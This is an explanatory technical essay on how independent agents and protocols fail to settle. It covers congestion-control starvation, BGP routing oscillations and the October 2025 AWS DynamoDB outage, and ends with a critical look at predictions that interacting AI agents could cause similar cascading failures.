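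The most lopsided result involves explicit congestion notification, in which a router marks packets to warn of congestion before it has to discard any. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues (2024) found in *BBRv3 in the public Internet* that, with this feature on, a single BBRv3 flow could take more than 99 per cent of the capacity when competing with five CUBIC flows. A clearer signal evidently does not help much if senders respond to it differently.

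In *Prudentia*, Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024) tested popular commercial internet services against each other and found similar imbalances. One file distribution service left competing applications with as little as 16 per cent of their fair share.

### Starvation under a single rule

Even a common rule is not always enough. Arun and colleagues proved this for a family of algorithms that, like BBR, use delay to keep queues short. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

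- The algorithm is deterministic, meaning that the same measurements always lead to the same sending rate.
- Alone on a link, it eventually uses at least some fixed fraction *f* of the capacity. Even one per cent would do.
- Alone on a perfect link, its round-trip time settles into a narrow range, never wider than *δ*.
- The path can add up to *D* of delay that has nothing to do with congestion, and *D* is more than twice *δ*. Wi-Fi equipment that batches acknowledgements can add tens of milliseconds, and the amount can differ between flows.

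Under these conditions, for any ratio *s*, however large, two flows using the same algorithm can share a link and one can get at least *s* times the throughput of the other. This imbalance, called starvation, does not even out over time.

The difficulty is that the algorithm must represent an enormous range of speeds with a small range of delays. For example, an algorithm that tries to keep four 1,500-byte packets in the queue adds 0.5 milliseconds of delay on a link of 96 megabits per second (Mb/s), but only 0.05 milliseconds on a link ten times as fast. An error of 0.45 milliseconds in the delay estimate can therefore change the sending rate tenfold.

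The proof applies this to an endless series of links, each *s*/*f* times as fast as the one before. The algorithm settles at some delay on each link, always within the same limited range. Because there are infinitely many links and the range is limited, two links, with capacities *C*₁ and *C*₂, must have almost the same delay even though *C*₂ is at least *s*/*f* times *C*₁.

Now two flows share one link with capacity *C*₁ + *C*₂. Each flow's path adds just enough unrelated delay that the first flow measures exactly what it would have measured alone on the slow link, and the second what it would have measured alone on the fast one. The delays are so similar that this never takes more than *D*. The algorithm is deterministic, so each flow sends as it would have alone. The first gets at most *C*₁, and the second gets at least *f* × *C*₂, which is at least *s* × *C*₁. The system has settled on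 a very unequal split, and neither flow receives any sign that something is wrong.

The theorem shows only that such situations exist, and its proof relies on specially chosen starting states and delays. Arun and colleagues therefore looked for starvation in ordinary conditions, using real software on an emulated 120 Mb/s link. When two BBR flows had round trips of 40 and 80 milliseconds, one averaged 107 Mb/s over a minute and the other 8.3. With Copa, another delay-based algorithm, a one-millisecond error in the timing of a single packet held one flow to 8.8 Mb/s while the other got 95. These ratios are far from infinite, which the researchers attribute partly to the limits of their emulator, but a user would notice a connection running at a tenth of the speed of another on the same link.

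The paper suggests several ways to avoid starvation. An algorithm could let its delay swing by more than half of the delay on the path that is unrelated to congestion. Reno and CUBIC already swing widely, and their speed depends on how often they lose packets rather than on one precise measurement. The constant rise and fall of Jacobson's rule, which looks like a flaw, therefore protects it against this kind of error. But both algorithms can still starve a flow that loses packets for reasons other than congestion. The paper suggests that explicit congestion marks might solve this if senders relied on them and ignored small losses.

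Another option is to decide in advance which speeds the algorithm must handle. If delay unrelated to congestion stays below 10 milliseconds and users accept a total delay of about 100, then according to the paper's calculations, an algorithm could cover a thousandfold range of speeds with no flow getting more than twice as much as another. Accepting a fourfold difference extends the range to a millionfold.

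*FRCC* (Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, May 2026) presented the first algorithm that provably limits unfairness despite such delays. Its senders use the congestion signal only to convey how many flows share the link. Each sender estimates the link's capacity separately and divides it by that number to find its share. An error in the signal then distorts a count, which varies much less than a speed. The researchers have built the algorithm into the Linux kernel, and it stayed fair in tests where leading algorithms starved some flows. To stay fair on the public internet, it would also have to work alongside senders that follow other rules.

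### A default that nobody had to obey

Jacobson and Karels could not force anyone to follow their rule. They put it into the TCP software of Berkeley's version of Unix, so computers that ran the software followed the rule by default. Nothing in the network checked whether a sender halved its window, and a sender that did not would have gained speed by slowing others down. The arrangement relied on computers sharing the same default and on people being willing to leave it unchanged.

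That default has become less common. Mishra, Sun and four colleagues examined 20,000 of the most popular websites in *The Great Internet TCP Congestion Control Census* (2019). CUBIC ran on about 36 per cent of them and BBR on 22 per cent, though BBR carried an estimated 40 per cent or more of all internet traffic. They predicted that some version of BBR would replace CUBIC as the dominant algorithm.

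This had not happened by 2023, at least by number of sites. *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey between June and October 2023 and found that BBR's share had shrunk. CUBIC was still the most popular, and some sites had gone back to it from BBRv1. Most early adopters that still used BBR had kept BBRv1, which oscillates against CUBIC. However, the number of websites using an algorithm is a poor measure of its share of traffic. According to *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026), CUBIC remains dominant and BBRv1 widespread, while Google uses BBRv3 for its search site, YouTube and traffic between its own data centres.

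Some of the rules are not public. In the 2023 survey, six per cent of the sites, including those of Apple and TikTok, used a family of algorithms that matched no known one. The researchers named it AkamaiCC after the content-delivery company Akamai. Another team's measurements, in *CCAnalyzer* (2024), suggest that Akamai has largely switched to BBR, so outsiders can evidently disagree about which rule a major sender follows. QUIC, a newer alternative to TCP, makes the rule even easier to change because its congestion control runs in ordinary application software instead of the operating system's core. Senders that used controllers trained by machine learning would have no written rule to identify.

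Jacobson wrote that software at the endpoints could keep total traffic within the network's capacity, but that only gateways, where the flows meet, had enough information to share that capacity fairly. Routers can now do this by fair queuing, which gives each flow its own queue and serves the queues in turn, so a sender that transmits too fast mostly delays its own traffic. *Understanding BBRv3 Performance in AQM-Enabled WiFi Networks* (Shrestha, Kua and Pokhrel, 2025) reports that BBRv3 and CUBIC shared a commercial Wi-Fi router's link much more fairly with a fair-queuing scheme switched on. But every operator of a congested link would have to install and pay for such a scheme. In *Congestion control algorithms are not fair*, Arun (2022) hopes that an algorithm immune to starvation could avoid that expense, at least where no sender is malicious.

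## Routing between independent networks: policies that can never all be satisfied

Computers on the internet set how fast they send packets, but the networks between them determine the path those packets take. These networks belong to thousands of separate owners, including internet providers, companies and universities. Engineers call each independently run network an autonomous system. Autonomous systems exchange information about routes using a shared set of rules, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP).

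A network announces its own addresses to its neighbours. A neighbour that uses the route adds its own number to the announcement and may pass it on, so every announcement lists the networks along the way. If a network finds its own number in the list, it discards the route, because packets would loop. For each destination, a router selects one best route from those its neighbours offer. It can then offer that route, or nothing, to each of its other neighbours.

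On the ARPANET, every node looked for the path with the lowest total weight, and all the nodes used the same link weights. In BGP, each operator gives routes a score called local preference, and path length matters only between routes with equal scores. Operators set these scores for commercial or technical reasons and seldom publish them. Routers apply the scores automatically, so each network behaves as an agent with a private goal. Since the scores don't depend on how busy a link is, BGP avoids the ARPANET's cycle of delays and detours, but it can still oscillate when the operators' policies can't all be satisfied at once.

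### Three networks that never settle

Suppose networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to a destination, network 0. Each network's policy ranks a route through a neighbour above its direct link: 1 through 3, 3 through 2, and 2 through 1. The policy allows this detour only if the neighbour is using its own direct link. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong call a four-network version of this arrangement BAD GADGET in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (2002). The three-network version here follows Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan's *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (2005).

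| Step | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | direct | via 1 | direct | |
| 1 | via 3 | via 1 | direct | 1 prefers the route that 3 offers |
| 2 | via 3 | direct | direct | 1 no longer offers its direct route |
| 3 | via 3 | direct | via 2 | 3 prefers the route that 2 offers |
| 4 | direct | direct | via 2 | 3 no longer offers its direct route |
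| 5 | direct | via 1 | via 2 | 2 prefers the route that 1 offers |
| 6 | direct | via 1 | direct | 2 no longer offers its direct route |

After step 6 the networks are back where they started, and the cycle repeats.

Better timing would not help in BAD GADGET, because it has no stable state. In a stable state, each network would use its detour exactly when the neighbour on that detour was using its direct link. Detours and direct links would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks. The two agents in the server example, by contrast, could have reached an even split by taking turns.

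In this sequence, packets still arrive at every step, because each chain of detours ends in a direct link. The harm is that paths keep changing and routers keep exchanging announcements. In *Routing regardless of Network Stability*, Laekhanukit, Vetta and Wilfong (2013) proved that for some kinds of policy every packet can get through even if the network has no stable state. But their result needs a favourable order of updates and regular checks of where packets actually go, which BGP does not include. They also note that a stable state can leave some networks cut off, since a network may refuse every route its neighbours offer.

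### Two networks with two stable outcomes

Without network 3, suppose networks 1 and 2 each prefer to go through the other, a case Griffin and colleagues call DISAGREE. There are two stable outcomes: either 1 goes through 2 while 2 goes direct, or the reverse. If both start on their direct links, whichever updates first gets its detour. The other has to stay on its direct link, because its preferred route would now lead back to itself.

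Gao and Rexford (2001) point out in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* that DISAGREE can also oscillate. If both networks stop using their direct links at the same moment, each sends its packets to the other. Their preferred routes are then no longer available, and if both return to their direct links together, the cycle can start again. It ends as soon as one network updates before the other.

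Any network with two stable outcomes can oscillate forever under some timing of the updates. A network with only one stable outcome may also fail to converge. An earlier paper by Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, *Policy Disputes in Path-Vector Protocols*, describes a relative of BAD GADGET called NAUGHTY GADGET. Only one of its 81 possible states is stable, and it can cycle among some of the others indefinitely.

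### Dispute wheels

To study such cases, Griffin and colleagues defined the stable paths problem. One node of a network is the destination, and every other node has a ranked list of permitted paths to it, with "no path" last. A solution assigns each node a path so that no node could get one it ranks higher by extending a neighbour's path. A solution is therefore an equilibrium, though a node may not get the path it ranks first.

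Deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method can decide every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each variable becomes a copy of DISAGREE, whose two outcomes stand for true and false. Each clause becomes a BAD GADGET, modified so that it can stabilize only if the variables satisfy that clause. The whole network therefore has a stable state exactly when the puzzle has an answer.

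A simpler structure, the dispute wheel, gives a useful partial test. It is a ring of two or more nodes, *u*₁ to *u*ₖ, with two paths for each node:

- a spoke *Q*ᵢ, which leads from *u*ᵢ to the destination
- a rim section *R*ᵢ, which leads from *u*ᵢ to the next node on the ring, *u*ᵢ₊₁

Each node permits both its own spoke and a detour along *R*ᵢ and then the next node's spoke *Q*ᵢ₊₁. It ranks the detour at least as high as its own spoke. In BAD GADGET, the direct links are the spokes and the links between the three networks form the rim.

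Griffin and colleagues proved three things about networks without a dispute wheel:

- The stable paths problem has exactly one solution.
- A simplified model of BGP always reaches that solution, whatever the order of updates, as long as the nodes eventually process every message.
- Both statements remain true after any set of links fails.

A network's stability can depend on a single link. The paper's example, BAD BACKUP, has only one stable state, and it turns into BAD GADGET when one link breaks.

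The absence of a dispute wheel guarantees that routing will settle, but routing can also settle when a dispute wheel exists. In an example from Feamster and colleagues, each of three networks prefers a three-link route through both of the others, then its direct link, then a two-link route. These preferences form a dispute wheel. But a network can get its first choice only if a neighbour uses a two-link route, which that neighbour ranks last, so all three settle on their direct links.

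The wheel also explains why routing by fixed distances is stable. If every node preferred shorter paths, each detour on a wheel could be no longer than the spoke it replaced:

length(*R*ᵢ) + length(*Q*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ length(*Q*ᵢ)

Adding up these inequalities around the ring cancels the spoke lengths, because each appears once on either side. The total length of the rim must then be zero or less, which is impossible if every link has a positive length. The argument does not cover the ARPANET, whose link lengths changed with the traffic.

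An operator can't easily check for a wheel, because that requires knowing the other networks' private rankings. There is also no simple remedy for an oscillation already under way. Routers can temporarily ignore a route that changes too often, but Griffin and colleagues point out that this only slows the oscillation. It also hides the cause, since a policy conflict then looks the same as a faulty router.

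### How business contracts keep routes stable

Gao and Rexford looked for conditions that each network could follow without revealing its policy. They started from the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet. Two peers, usually of similar size, carry traffic between their own customers without charging each other. The paper proves that routes always converge, even after links or whole networks fail, under these conditions:

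1. **Preference.** A network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
2. **Export.** A network offers its own routes and its customers' routes to everyone, but offers routes from peers and providers only to its customers.
3. **No cycle of providers.** No network is its own provider through a chain of other providers.

The proof settles the networks' routes in two passes. The first goes up the hierarchy, from customers to providers. A network that has routes through customers chooses one of them, and the customer routes available to it depend only on networks below it, which have already settled. The second pass goes down from providers to customers and covers the networks that found no customer route. By the time each of these chooses, its providers have settled, and any route a peer offers it was settled in the first pass. Because the networks' choices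 never depend on each other in a circle, they cannot keep changing routes forever.

These conditions leave operators much more freedom than shortest-path routing does. An operator can rank its customers' routes in any order, and do the same with the routes from its peers and providers.

Operators also have their own reasons to comply. A provider doesn't have to pay a customer to carry traffic, so customer routes are attractive. A network that passed one provider's routes to another would be carrying traffic between two companies while paying both. Cycles of providers are unlikely because networks tend to buy from larger ones. A city network buys from a regional one and a regional network from a national one, but a national network is unlikely to buy from a city network. Gao and Rexford suggested that such habits might explain why the internet had not yet suffered a BGP oscillation of this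 kind. These habits prevent conflicts like DISAGREE. If networks 1 and 2 are peers and the destination is a customer of both, each breaks the preference condition by choosing the peer's route over the customer's.

However, Feamster, Balakrishnan and Rexford argue in *Some Foundational Problems in Interdomain Routing* that no single network can make sure this guarantee applies, because the condition on cycles concerns the whole internet. They add that networks may have legitimate reasons to deviate, such as a special contract to carry traffic between two peers.

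Contracts can also be more complicated than customer, provider or peer. In 2001, the provider PSINet ended its peering with another provider, AboveNet, which could then no longer reach PSINet's customers. AboveNet bought a connection from a third company, Verio, to reach only those customers. Feamster and colleagues explain that this made AboveNet a customer of Verio, so the preference condition would require Verio to favour AboveNet's routes to other destinations as well.

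### What is left under full autonomy

Feamster and colleagues also asked how much freedom networks could keep without such contracts. They assumed that every network may rank routes without consulting the others and may withhold any route from any neighbour. In their model, the only safeguard is a rule that accepts or rejects each network's ranking based on that ranking alone. The rule must treat all networks alike, whatever their identifying numbers. It must also let a network keep its existing ranking when new networks join and add paths.

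They proved two results about any such rule:

- If it accepts even one ranking that places a path of at least *n* + 2 links above a path of *n* links, then some combination of accepted rankings and withheld routes can oscillate forever.
- If it accepts a ranking that places a path of *n* + 1 links above one of *n* links, then some combination of accepted rankings contains a dispute wheel. Such a wheel may cause an oscillation, as it does in BAD GADGET, but does not have to.

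The proof of the first result copies one network's ranking of routes to other networks, changing the numbers to match. The rule must accept these copies because it treats all networks alike. Three copies can form a ring in which each network prefers a detour through the next one. If the networks withhold every route outside the ring, the ring oscillates as BAD GADGET does.

In practice, a rule that guarantees stability can therefore allow little except a preference for paths that cross fewer networks, with operators using their own judgement only to break ties. Operators commonly rank routes solely by the neighbour each route goes through first, but even this modest freedom is too much to guarantee stability. Feamster and colleagues found an example in which three networks that rank routes this way can oscillate even when none of them withholds a route.

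One possible compromise is to let each network set a cost for its own outgoing links, while every network ranks routes by their total cost. Routing then always converges, and an operator can still steer traffic by changing its costs. But all the networks must count each other's costs in full. Suppose instead that each counts the costs beyond its own first link at only half their value. In the ring of three networks, let every direct link cost 1 and every link to the next network cost 0.4. The routes then have these costs:

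| Route | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Through one neighbour | 0.4 + ½ × 1 | 0.9 |
| Direct | 1 | 1.0 |
| Through both neighbours | 0.4 + ½ × (0.4 + 1) | 1.1 |

Each network now prefers the detour through one neighbour over its direct link, which recreates BAD GADGET. According to the paper, for any discount between zero and one, some choice of costs produces this problem.

### An oscillation seen inside networks

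Engineers have observed persistent BGP oscillations in practice, but the best-documented kind happens among the routers of a single network. McPherson (2002), in *BGP Persistent Route Oscillation Condition*, traces it to the combination of the multi-exit discriminator (MED) with two techniques that large networks use to limit how many routes their routers exchange. The MED is a number that a neighbouring network connected in several places can use to request traffic at one of them.

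In *Robust Path-Vector Routing Despite Inconsistent Route Preferences*, Jaggard and Ramachandran give an example of a network with two routers, A and B, and three exits toward the destination. Exit C leads to one neighbouring network. Exits D and E lead to another, which has asked to receive traffic at E rather than D. Each router follows that request and otherwise chooses the nearest exit it knows about. For both routers, D is nearest, then C, then E.

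1. A uses D. B has heard about D from A but uses E, because the neighbour asked for E.
2. A hears about E from B. The neighbour's request now rules out D, and C is nearer than E, so A switches to C.
3. B hears about C from A. Since C is nearer than E, B switches to C and stops offering E.
4. A no longer knows about E, so nothing rules out D. A returns to D and stops offering C, and B has to go back to E.

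The stable paths problem can't represent router A, because A has no fixed ranking. It prefers D to C if it knows only those two, but C to D once it also knows about E. Jaggard and Ramachandran proved that for any router with this kind of inconsistency, there is a network that oscillates even though all its other routers have fixed rankings. One remedy is for routers to pass on some routes they aren't using, so that A always knows about E, but this takes more memory and more messages.

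It is less clear whether conflicts between companies have caused similar oscillations. Griffin and colleagues wrote in 2002 that nobody knew whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability that others had measured between networks.

### Backup links that stay in use

Policies can also conflict without causing any oscillation. Griffin and Huston (2005), in *BGP Wedgies*, describe networks that settle into a stable state that nobody intended. In their simplest example, network 1 has a main link to provider 4 and a backup link to provider 2. Network 2 is a customer of network 3, and networks 3 and 4 are peers. Network 1 has asked network 2 to use the backup link only as a last resort. Traffic from network 2 therefore normally goes through 3 and 4 to reach 1. This is what happens if the main link fails:

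1. Networks 4 and 3 withdraw their routes. Network 2 turns to the backup link and offers that route to 3, which offers it to 4. All traffic now uses the backup link, as intended.
2. The main link comes back, and network 4 offers the original route to network 3 again.
3. Network 3 keeps the route through network 2, because 2 is its customer and 4 is only a peer. It therefore never offers network 2 the route through 4.
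4. Network 2 knows of no route except the backup link and continues to use it.

This is a realistic case of DISAGREE, because networks 2 and 3 each prefer to route through the other. Network 3 follows Gao and Rexford's preference condition, but network 2 breaks it by ranking a customer's route last, as that customer requested.

Like a metastable failure, the unintended state outlasts the failure that caused it, although packets still arrive. To end it, network 1 must shut down the backup link while that link is carrying its traffic. With two backup providers, the repair is harder to find. Shutting down one backup link only moves the traffic to the other, so network 1 has to shut down both at once, even though one appears idle. Griffin and Huston stress that no single operator has enough information to find the cause, since it lies partly in the policies of distant networks. They do not estimate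 how often such states occur. Griffin (2018) still told network operators in *BGP Wedgies, and how to avoid them* that they would have to intervene by hand.

### How closely networks follow the conditions

Most operators appear to follow the preference condition, but a substantial minority do not. In one survey, 77 operators said they always rank customers' routes above those of peers and providers, leaving backup links aside, and 16 said they don't. Breaking the condition can contribute to an oscillation only if other networks also have conflicting preferences in a ring.

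Networks may be following the condition less than they once did. In *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies*, Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues (2023) found that some networks give the same local preference to neighbours with different business relationships. They concluded that these relationships now influence the choice of path less than they used to. If so, the internet's stability depends less on the incentives that Gao and Rexford described, though the measurements do not show that routes have become less stable.

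Networks show little sign of returning to shortest-path routing. Koçak, den Otter and colleagues studied about 12,000 address blocks belonging to research and education networks. For roughly 88 per cent of the blocks, the network ignored path length when choosing among its providers' routes. Gao and Rexford's conditions allow networks to ignore path length, but a rule that guaranteed stability under full autonomy would not.

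### When only some networks change their rule

Because no one controls all the networks, any new rule spreads gradually, and a mixture of old and new rules can be less stable than either alone. Secure versions of BGP could create such a mixture. They use digital signatures so that a network can verify that an announcement passed through the networks it lists. A route is fully secure only if every network on it takes part.

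A small change to the backup example shows the problem. Suppose network 2 reaches network 1 through a customer, network 5, instead of a backup link. Networks 1 to 4 have adopted secure routing, but network 5 has not. Network 2's operator puts security first, so it prefers the secure route through networks 3 and 4 to the insecure one through its customer. Network 3's operator puts business first, so it prefers the insecure route through its customer, network 2, to the secure one through its peer, network 4.

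Each of the two networks again prefers to go through the other, so there are two stable outcomes. In one, both networks use the secure route. But if the link between networks 4 and 1 fails and comes back, both remain on the insecure route. This second outcome exists only because network 2 has changed its priorities and network 3 has not. If both operators put security first, or both put business first, there would be only one stable outcome.

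Other changes can help even if only one network adopts them. In *Neighbor-Specific BGP*, Wang, Schapira and Rexford (2009) propose that a network choose a best route separately for each neighbour, from among the routes it is willing to offer that neighbour. Under the present rule, a network in BAD GADGET stops offering its direct route as soon as it prefers a detour for its own traffic. With this change, it could take the detour and still offer the direct route to its neighbour.

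If all three networks did this, each would get its favourite route, but only one needs to do it to stop the oscillation. If network 3 always offers its direct route, network 1 always takes it. Network 1 then never offers a direct route to network 2, so network 2 stays on its own direct link, and network 3 can always go through network 2. Network 3 would have to send its own packets and network 1's along different paths, which Wang and colleagues say existing routers can do.

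## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025: one race, one collapse and one oscillation

The owners of separate networks keep their policies private, which makes the cause of a bad state hard to find. Amazon, however, owned every program involved in the October 2025 outage at its Northern Virginia data centres, and its engineers still needed more than 14 hours to restore normal service.

All of these were ordinary written programs, and none was a learned agent. Several still count as agents, because they changed the system without a person's approval. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business, describes three distinct failures (times are Pacific):

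| Failure | Began | What engineers did by hand | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between two address updaters | 11:48 p.m., 19 October | Restored the addresses | 2:25 a.m. |
| Collapse of the server manager | 2:25 a.m. | Limited incoming work and restarted machines | 5:28 a.m. |
| Oscillating health checks | 5:30 a.m. | Switched off automatic failover | 9:36 a.m. |

### Two updaters and an old plan

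DynamoDB is a database in which many of Amazon's other services keep their own records. To reach it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory, and receives the addresses of load balancers that pass requests on to the database. Machines fail and new ones are added all the time, so AWS updates these directory entries automatically.

A program called the Planner watched the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan that listed them and set each one's share of the traffic. A second program, the Enactor, copied the plan into the directory. Three identical Enactors ran independently, each in a different group of data centres, so that updates would continue if one group failed. Each Enactor checked once, before starting, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through a list of endpoints, the names other programs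 use to reach the database.

On 19 October the following happened:

1. The first Enactor checked its plan and began to apply it. It ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
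5. At about the same time, the first Enactor reached the database's main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan. Because that plan was now in force, every address for the main endpoint disappeared.
7. With the active plan gone, no Enactor could apply another one.

Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which overlapping actions finish. The first Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor wrote its plan. Suppose plan 100 was in force when the first Enactor checked plan 101, so the check passed. If plan 160 was in force by the time that Enactor wrote to the main endpoint, a second check just before the write would have stopped it.

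Each write was a transaction, which the directory accepts completely or not at all. This kept two Enactors from mixing their plans at one endpoint, but it did not compare the plans' ages. Comparing them inside the transaction would have closed the gap between checking and writing. The clean-up also needed to check that the plan it was about to delete was not in use.

Gergely argues in *What caused the large AWS outage?* that the designers must have expected Enactors to overtake each other. An old plan would normally do little harm, since it was internally consistent and a newer one would soon replace it. But in this outage, the clean-up turned an outdated plan into an empty one. Gergely also lists questions that AWS left open, including why the first Enactor slowed down and whether the same race had happened before.

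The extra copies of the Enactor protected the database against the loss of a data centre, but they also made this failure possible, because it required one Enactor to overtake another.

Engineers identified the DNS fault at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 they had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the addresses by 2:25, and customers regained access to the database over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded saved copies of the empty entry.

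### A server manager that could not catch up

Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual computers, called instances, that run on Amazon's physical servers. For each physical server, a server manager holds a lease, which is a time-limited record that the server is under its control. The manager renews each lease with a check every few minutes. These checks depended on the database.

While the database was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Existing instances kept running, but the manager could not start new ones on a server without a lease, so customers who requested new instances received an "insufficient capacity" error.

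When the database returned at 2:25 a.m., the manager began renewing leases across the whole fleet. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished. The manager queued more attempts behind them and went into congestion collapse, as the internet had in 1986.

AWS gave no figures for the queue, but a hypothetical example shows how it can stay stuck. Suppose the manager can process 100 attempts a minute, each attempt expires after ten minutes, and 5,000 arrive together. The manager finishes 1,000 in time. The other 4,000 expire, and 4,000 new attempts join the back of the queue. If the manager still spends time on the expired attempts, it needs another 40 minutes to get through them. By then the new attempts have expired too, so the manager stays busy but never renews another lease.

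Restarting the manager empties the queue, and limiting incoming work keeps it short. If the engineers in this example restart the manager and then let in 90 attempts per minute, each attempt finishes almost immediately, and all 4,000 remaining servers have leases within 45 minutes.

AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation. They cautiously tried several steps, to avoid further damage. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines. Every server had a lease again by 5:28, three hours after the database had recovered.

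### The research on metastable failure

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this kind of failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. They describe such failures as outliers that are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since specialists in control systems, operations research and health care already knew of similar problems. Nagle's 1984 account of colliding retransmissions supports that criticism.

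Bronson and colleagues distinguish three conditions. A stable system recovers from a temporary overload on its own. A vulnerable system handles its normal load, but a large enough shock, called the trigger, can push it into metastable failure. In this third condition, what they call the sustaining effect keeps the overload going.

Operators deliberately run vulnerable systems because doing so is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its owner adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that handles 90 per cent of requests. The system can now serve 3,000 requests a second, since only 300 reach the database. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

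The server manager was vulnerable in the same sense, because it could keep up with routine checks but not with a whole fleet of expired leases. The database failure was the trigger, and the repeated attempts were the sustaining effect. The collapse began only when the trigger ended, because the database's return released all the waiting work at once. A shorter database failure might not have caused the collapse, because fewer leases would have expired.

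Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that were metastable or plausibly so. They also studied one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers' errors and undetected bugs triggered about 45 per cent, and sudden surges in load about 35 per cent. In over 55 per cent, operators had to reduce the load directly. One of the Amazon cases, in December 2021, began with an undetected bug and lasted more than nine hours, sustained by retries. These percentages are rough because the search covered only incidents that companies chose to publish, and many reports lacked detail.

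For Farahbakhsh and colleagues, settling down has an exact meaning. They give each component a potential, a number that is zero in its good states and that its own actions never increase. For a server with *Q* requests in its queue and room to process *s* per step, a suitable potential is

max(0, *Q* − *s*)

Only other components or the outside world can raise a component's potential. If the system has no closed loop of the kind described in the theorem, at least one component's potential falls to zero whatever its neighbours do. The others then have a settled neighbour, and the same argument repeats until all have settled. Gao and Rexford's proof about business contracts follows a similar order.

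*The Ghost in the Datacenter* classifies the DynamoDB race as a metastable failure, but the label fits the server manager better. The empty directory entry also outlasted the race, but it persisted because the Enactors could not write a new plan, not because an overload sustained it.

Predicting such failures is still laborious. Five months before the outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposed combining queueing formulas, simulations and working imitations of a service to refine a model until it predicted when the service was vulnerable. An engineer using this method on the server manager would still have had to think of a case in which most of the leases expired together.

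### Health checks that kept changing their answer

Once instances could start again, another program, the Network Manager, had to send each one its network settings. It had a backlog from the night and fell behind at 6:21 a.m., so new instances were running without a working network connection.

This disrupted the Network Load Balancer, a service that spreads customers' traffic over their instances. Its health checkers test each part of the system and remove whatever fails from the DNS directory. Because they had begun to use new instances with incomplete network settings, some checks failed on healthy equipment. If the next check passed, the equipment went back into service, so working capacity kept disappearing and returning.

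The changing results gave the checkers more work, which slowed them down. Late checks then triggered automatic failover, a safeguard that moves traffic away from an entire group of data centres. As with the gaming platform's cluster manager, a program designed to remove broken machines was removing working ones. Customers saw connection errors where the remaining capacity was too small for the traffic.

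Monitoring systems detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned all the healthy capacity to service and ended the connection errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

It is unclear whether this oscillation could have sustained itself. The Network Manager did not return to normal speed until 10:36, an hour after engineers intervened, so the original cause was present throughout the oscillation. The server manager, by contrast, stayed stuck after its original problem had ended.

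Automatic repairs also made the outage worse for Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, which replaces a machine when its login credentials expire. During the outage, Redshift began replacements that could not finish because EC2 could not start new machines. This left the affected groups of machines stuck halfway through a change and unable to answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m. but did not finish restoring these groups until 4:05 the next morning.

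### The repairs Amazon announced

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide. It intended to fix the race and add protections against applying a wrong plan before turning them back on. AWS could switch off every copy at once because it controlled them all, whereas the networks in a routing dispute have separate owners, none of whom can decide for the others.

AWS planned to cap the capacity that a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. Like the ARPANET's half-hop limit, the cap makes each reaction smaller. A faulty check could still alternate between pass and fail, but more equipment would stay in service.

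AWS also promised to test the server manager's recovery, in addition to its existing large-scale tests. For the systems that distribute network settings, it planned to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue. Engineers had imposed limits by hand during the outage, and an automatic limit could act before a backlog became unmanageable.

### Two predictions about AI agents

Joe Vaccaro, an executive at the network-equipment company Cisco, uses this outage as a warning in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026). Vaccaro imagines a database that slows down, prompting a performance agent to double its capacity. A cost agent sees what looks like waste and starts merging database machines, while a routing agent sends more traffic to the database. Two minutes later the database is down, and engineers need three days to work out why, because each agent's decision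 looks sensible in its log.

Vaccaro expects agents to multiply such interactions in three ways. Several agents may solve the same problem and undo each other's work, as when one moves jobs from queue A to queue B and another moves them back. An agent may be unable to tell whether another agent's change was deliberate or a mistake that it should reverse. One agent's change to a service may prompt a second agent to change another service, so that the original conditions are gone by the time people investigate. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of agents. Going from ten agents to twenty, for example, raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

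The 2:17 a.m. outage is invented, and the real cases that Vaccaro cites involved conventional programs. Those cases also support a narrower claim than "everything worked". AWS called its race a "latent defect", and a dormant bug contributed to the Azure outage on Vaccaro's list. The third case, at the internet company Cloudflare, is closer to the argument, because a change in permissions produced an oversized file that another program correctly refused. The first two mechanisms do not require AI either, since two simple scripts can move jobs back and forth forever. Agents add a wider range of possible actions, taken within seconds. Vaccaro notes that engineers now limit such risks with change freezes and gradual rollouts, which depend on people having time to watch.

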